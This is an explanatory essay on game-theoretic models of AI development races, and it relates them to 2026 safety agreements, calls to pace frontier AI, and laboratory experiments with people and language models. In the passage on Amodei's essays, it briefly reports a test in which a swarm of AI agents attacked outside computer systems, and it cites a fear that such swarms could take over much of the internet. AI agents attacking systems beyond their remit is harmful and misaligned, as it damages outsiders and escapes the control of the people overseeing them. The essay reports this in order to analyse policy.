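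The penalty can also come from an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations. The model then has no committed punisher, so no developer has to slow down to enforce the agreement. An institution that punishes all UNSAFE conduct again causes over-regulation at low risk, while one that punishes only broken agreements improves safety in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone. A weaker penalty, taking 0.5 from the offender instead of 1, causes less over-regulation but also helps less in the dilemma zone. In either version, the regulator no longer needs to know the risk, but enforcement depends on reliable evidence of what signatories do. In the model, this evidence is available after every round without any effort to collect it.

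The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed on 29 September 2026, is a much weaker, voluntary commitment. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes a one-page text that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for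 finishing their work. In the model, a promise without a penalty gives no protection against cheats, and the threshold for safety returns to 0.78. A signatory might still lose its reputation if auditors published a breach, and a later law could add a penalty.

The results for binding agreements cover races between two developers, and Lenaerts and his co-authors leave larger agreements to future work. This is a serious gap, because in a larger race one developer that refused to sign could take the prize from all the signatories. If the signatories protected themselves by playing UNSAFE too, as they do in the two-sided model, a single refusal would leave no developer playing SAFE.

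Agreements between developers also leave out the people an accident would hurt. When that harm is counted, safety becomes best for everyone at a lower level of risk, but developers still have no reason to prefer commitment if the risk is below 0.34. Between those two levels, they openly refuse to sign and nobody penalises them. Copying successful rivals is also an unsafe way to discover the risk when a setback could be a catastrophe, because developers learn from accidents only after they happen.

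## Other views of AI races and the evidence from experiments

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, six years before the baseline model. The paper starts from a case in which an accident ruins every competitor, whoever caused it. Lenaerts and his co-authors touch on this case only in a supplement.

### When one team's accident ruins everyone

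In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

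Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The table gives the probability of disaster at that equilibrium, calculated from their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
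| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more knowledge does too. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level. If each team knows its own capability, weak teams compensate by cutting precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead. With e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of the next one chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

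Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know one another's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

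The danger in this model comes from the advantage teams gain by cutting corners and from how much each team minds losing. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and steering research towards methods in which cutting corners gives little advantage.

They would agree with Lenaerts that crowded races are usually more dangerous, but their model has no innovation zone. In it, teams gain nothing from getting AI sooner and all of them lose everything in a disaster, so complete safety is always best for the group and enforcing it could never be over-regulation.

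The finding about knowledge may be only a limited objection to Lenaerts's proposal for binding commitments, which depend on signatories seeing what their rivals do. The knowledge that does harm in *Racing to the Precipice* is about capability, while checking a commitment requires evidence of conduct. An inspector who reported only whether a company had kept its promises would avoid most of the problem. In practice, capability and conduct may be hard to separate, since a report on safety tests usually reveals something about what a system can do.

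### Responsible development as a problem of cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would lead competing companies to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They think competition can push companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like, because each fears that the others will get ahead. Suppose a company believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate if

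p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Each part of this condition gives one of their five factors, and most of these have a counterpart in the work of Lenaerts and his co-authors.

| Factor | What makes cooperation likelier | Closest counterpart in Lenaerts's models |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | a higher p | none, since developers copy and do not predict |
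| Shared upside | a higher a | rewards between careful developers |
| Low exposure | a higher b | committed developers who match the speed of a refuser |
| Low advantage | a lower c | penalties for those who cheat |
| Shared downside | a lower d | a higher setback risk |

When p is one half, the condition is the same as the one for risk dominance. It can be used to work out how much trust would help in an early race. In the 100-round race with s = 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.7, a developer does better by being careful if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. Trust could therefore make such a race safe, even though imitation would not. At a risk of 0.6, no amount of trust is enough, because against a careful rival a careless developer earns 61 per round and a careful one earns 51. Below a risk of about 0.67, the payoffs have to change for the race to be safe.

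In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the leading companies' position to this harder kind of game. If the comparison is right, talks that only build trust will not slow the companies down.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, doing safety research jointly, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding high standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. They also compare self-regulation schemes in the American nuclear industry and the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. This provides some real-world support for Lenaerts's view that a voluntary commitment needs to be backed by a penalty.

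Askell and colleagues differ from Lenaerts on rules that apply to everyone. They accept that bad regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk. But they think the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive. On this account, general rules help make competition tolerable in older industries. They also stress that AI can harm people who neither make nor buy it. If all the companies benefit from carelessness and only outsiders suffer, the companies have no shared interest in stopping, so neither cooperation among them nor Lenaerts's commitments will help.

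### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. They fear that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

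That request fits Lenaerts's position quite well. If nobody knows the risk yet, preparing the means to slow down keeps the choice open until there is better evidence, and it does little harm if the risk turns out to be low. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Of the 2026 proposals, this is the closest in form to a binding commitment, though it would have to hold among several companies rather than two.

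Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants all the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other companies had experienced milder incidents, so he thought each should act as if this one had been its own.

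In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better models, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

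Searches in English, French and Dutch found no statement by Lenaerts since 2022 on AI regulation, including these proposals and the EU AI Act. The model would support Amodei's advice if the prize were much larger than current income, the risk of a setback were high enough to make safety best for everyone, and developers would not slow down unless made to.

The longer the wait, the higher the risk must be to justify it. Suppose that a new model normally takes six months to develop and that the wait is added in full. A developer who skips a 90-day wait is then about 1.5 times as fast, and safety is best for the developers as a group if the setback risk is above 0.33. For a 14-day wait, the threshold is only 0.07. If an accident would also do outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.03 and 0.007. A person who accepts Lenaerts's model and expects harm on that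 scale should therefore support Amodei's speed limit even if the chance of disaster is a few per cent. The calculation makes short waits look better than they are, because in the model a precaution removes the whole risk, and two weeks of extra checks would not.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on how companies build AI. Lenaerts's model partly allows for this, because careful developers run no risk. But the risk for careless developers, p_r, stays the same however much safety research anyone does. Amodei sees gaining time for such research as the main reason to slow down, and the model leaves that benefit out.

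Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and customers and their rivals then copy them. This kind of imitation drives Lenaerts's model, but it spreads caution only if caution is profitable. In the early race with a setback risk of 0.6, careful developers would need an extra 20 per round to become risk-dominant, while the whole market for current products is worth 4. Customers could not supply that much, but better staff might make up the difference if they made a careful company nearly as fast as a careless one.

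Liability could have more effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. If a careless developer in the model had to pay outsiders for all their losses, D, the risk above which developers become careful would change from 1 − 1/(3s) to

(1 − 1/(3s)) × B/(B + D).

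With s = 1.5 and harm equal to the prize, it falls from 0.78 to 0.39. Unlike a fixed penalty for carelessness, liability costs companies little when accidents are rare and small, so it should appeal to anyone worried about over-regulation. But as Askell and colleagues point out, a harm can be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

### People in a laboratory race

All these arguments rest on assumptions about how competitors react to risk and to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han reported a test of such assumptions with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Lenaerts is not an author, but Fernández Domingos works partly in the ULB group that Lenaerts co-heads.

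They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and had each pair run one race. Each round used the payoffs of the baseline model without detection. Whoever had advanced furthest when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of UNSAFE moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

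These levels suit a test of the theory. Over the expected nine rounds, two always-safe players earn 59 points each and two always-unsafe players earn 68 × (1 − p_r). The first boundary is therefore at a risk of 13 per cent, and always-safe becomes risk-dominant over always-unsafe at 66 per cent. The 10 per cent group was in the innovation zone, the 60 per cent group near the top of the dilemma zone, and the 90 per cent group in the compliance zone. If developers behave as the theory predicts, UNSAFE play should drop sharply between 60 and 90 per cent.

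Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not make participants choose UNSAFE less often. From the second round on, they chose it 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between the two higher risks in advance, and the difference was far from significant. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

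The 10 per cent risk group played UNSAFE significantly more often than the other two. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group. In the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and control for nationality, age and sex, the effect of the risk level is no longer significant.

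Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these results are exploratory. The clearest was that players were more likely to play UNSAFE after their rival had done so. In the regression with all interactions, the odds of playing UNSAFE were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's UNSAFE move as after a SAFE one (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001), for players whose own last move was SAFE and whose position in the race was average. When the regression also included the player's first move, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002).

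The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, a larger lead was associated with less UNSAFE play, but the effect was not significant (coefficient −0.238 per step, p = 0.113). With the first move included, the coefficient was −0.296 and just significant (p = 0.048). If the player's own last move had been UNSAFE, a larger lead was associated with slightly more UNSAFE play.

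Even the response to rivals is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient for the response to rivals falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these coefficients as cause and effect.

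The result that fits Lenaerts's position least well comes from players who faced a 90 per cent risk. This level is in the compliance zone, where developers are expected to be careful without regulation. These players took the risk more than half the time, although two players who always did so could expect only 6.8 points each instead of 59. If companies behaved similarly, enforcing safety would help at high levels of risk as well as in the dilemma zone.

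The best defence of the model is that it describes behaviour after developers have had many chances to copy more successful ones, whereas each participant played only once. But the leading AI companies may not get many chances either. To match the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume very weak imitation, in which a player has only about a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 50 points more. With imitation this weak, the zones blend gradually into one another, and a regulator cannot rely on a high risk to make developers careful.

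The results also suggest that conditional strategies matter more than the baseline paper found. In its early races, a conditionally safe developer loses a step at the start, and this decides the race. But real players switch back and forth, so one who has fallen behind can still recover. Many also began with UNSAFE and then reacted to their rival, a strategy missing from the baseline model. Fernández Domingos and Han added it to a new version of the model. Under strong imitation, always-unsafe prevails in this version at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the added strategy at 60 per cent, and conditional safety at 90 per cent.

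If people do respond to others' caution by being cautious themselves, agreements that let competitors see one another's conduct become more promising, and so do first steps such as Anthropic's. Fernández Domingos and Han draw a similar lesson and recommend reducing competitive pressure through monitoring and credible commitments. Their experiment did not test this recommendation, since every participant faced the same competition. It also involved small sums and no harm to outsiders.

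### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Han, Fernández Domingos and a group of Vietnamese researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models played the same game. Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or only renaming the two moves, could change what it did next.

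The language models had no common strategy. Two with similar overall rates of UNSAFE play could respond differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. In races with three to five players, UNSAFE play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Lenaerts's model predicts more recklessness in crowded early races. Some of the language models followed the game poorly, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction. The results are a stronger argument against using language models as stand-ins for companies when testing a policy.
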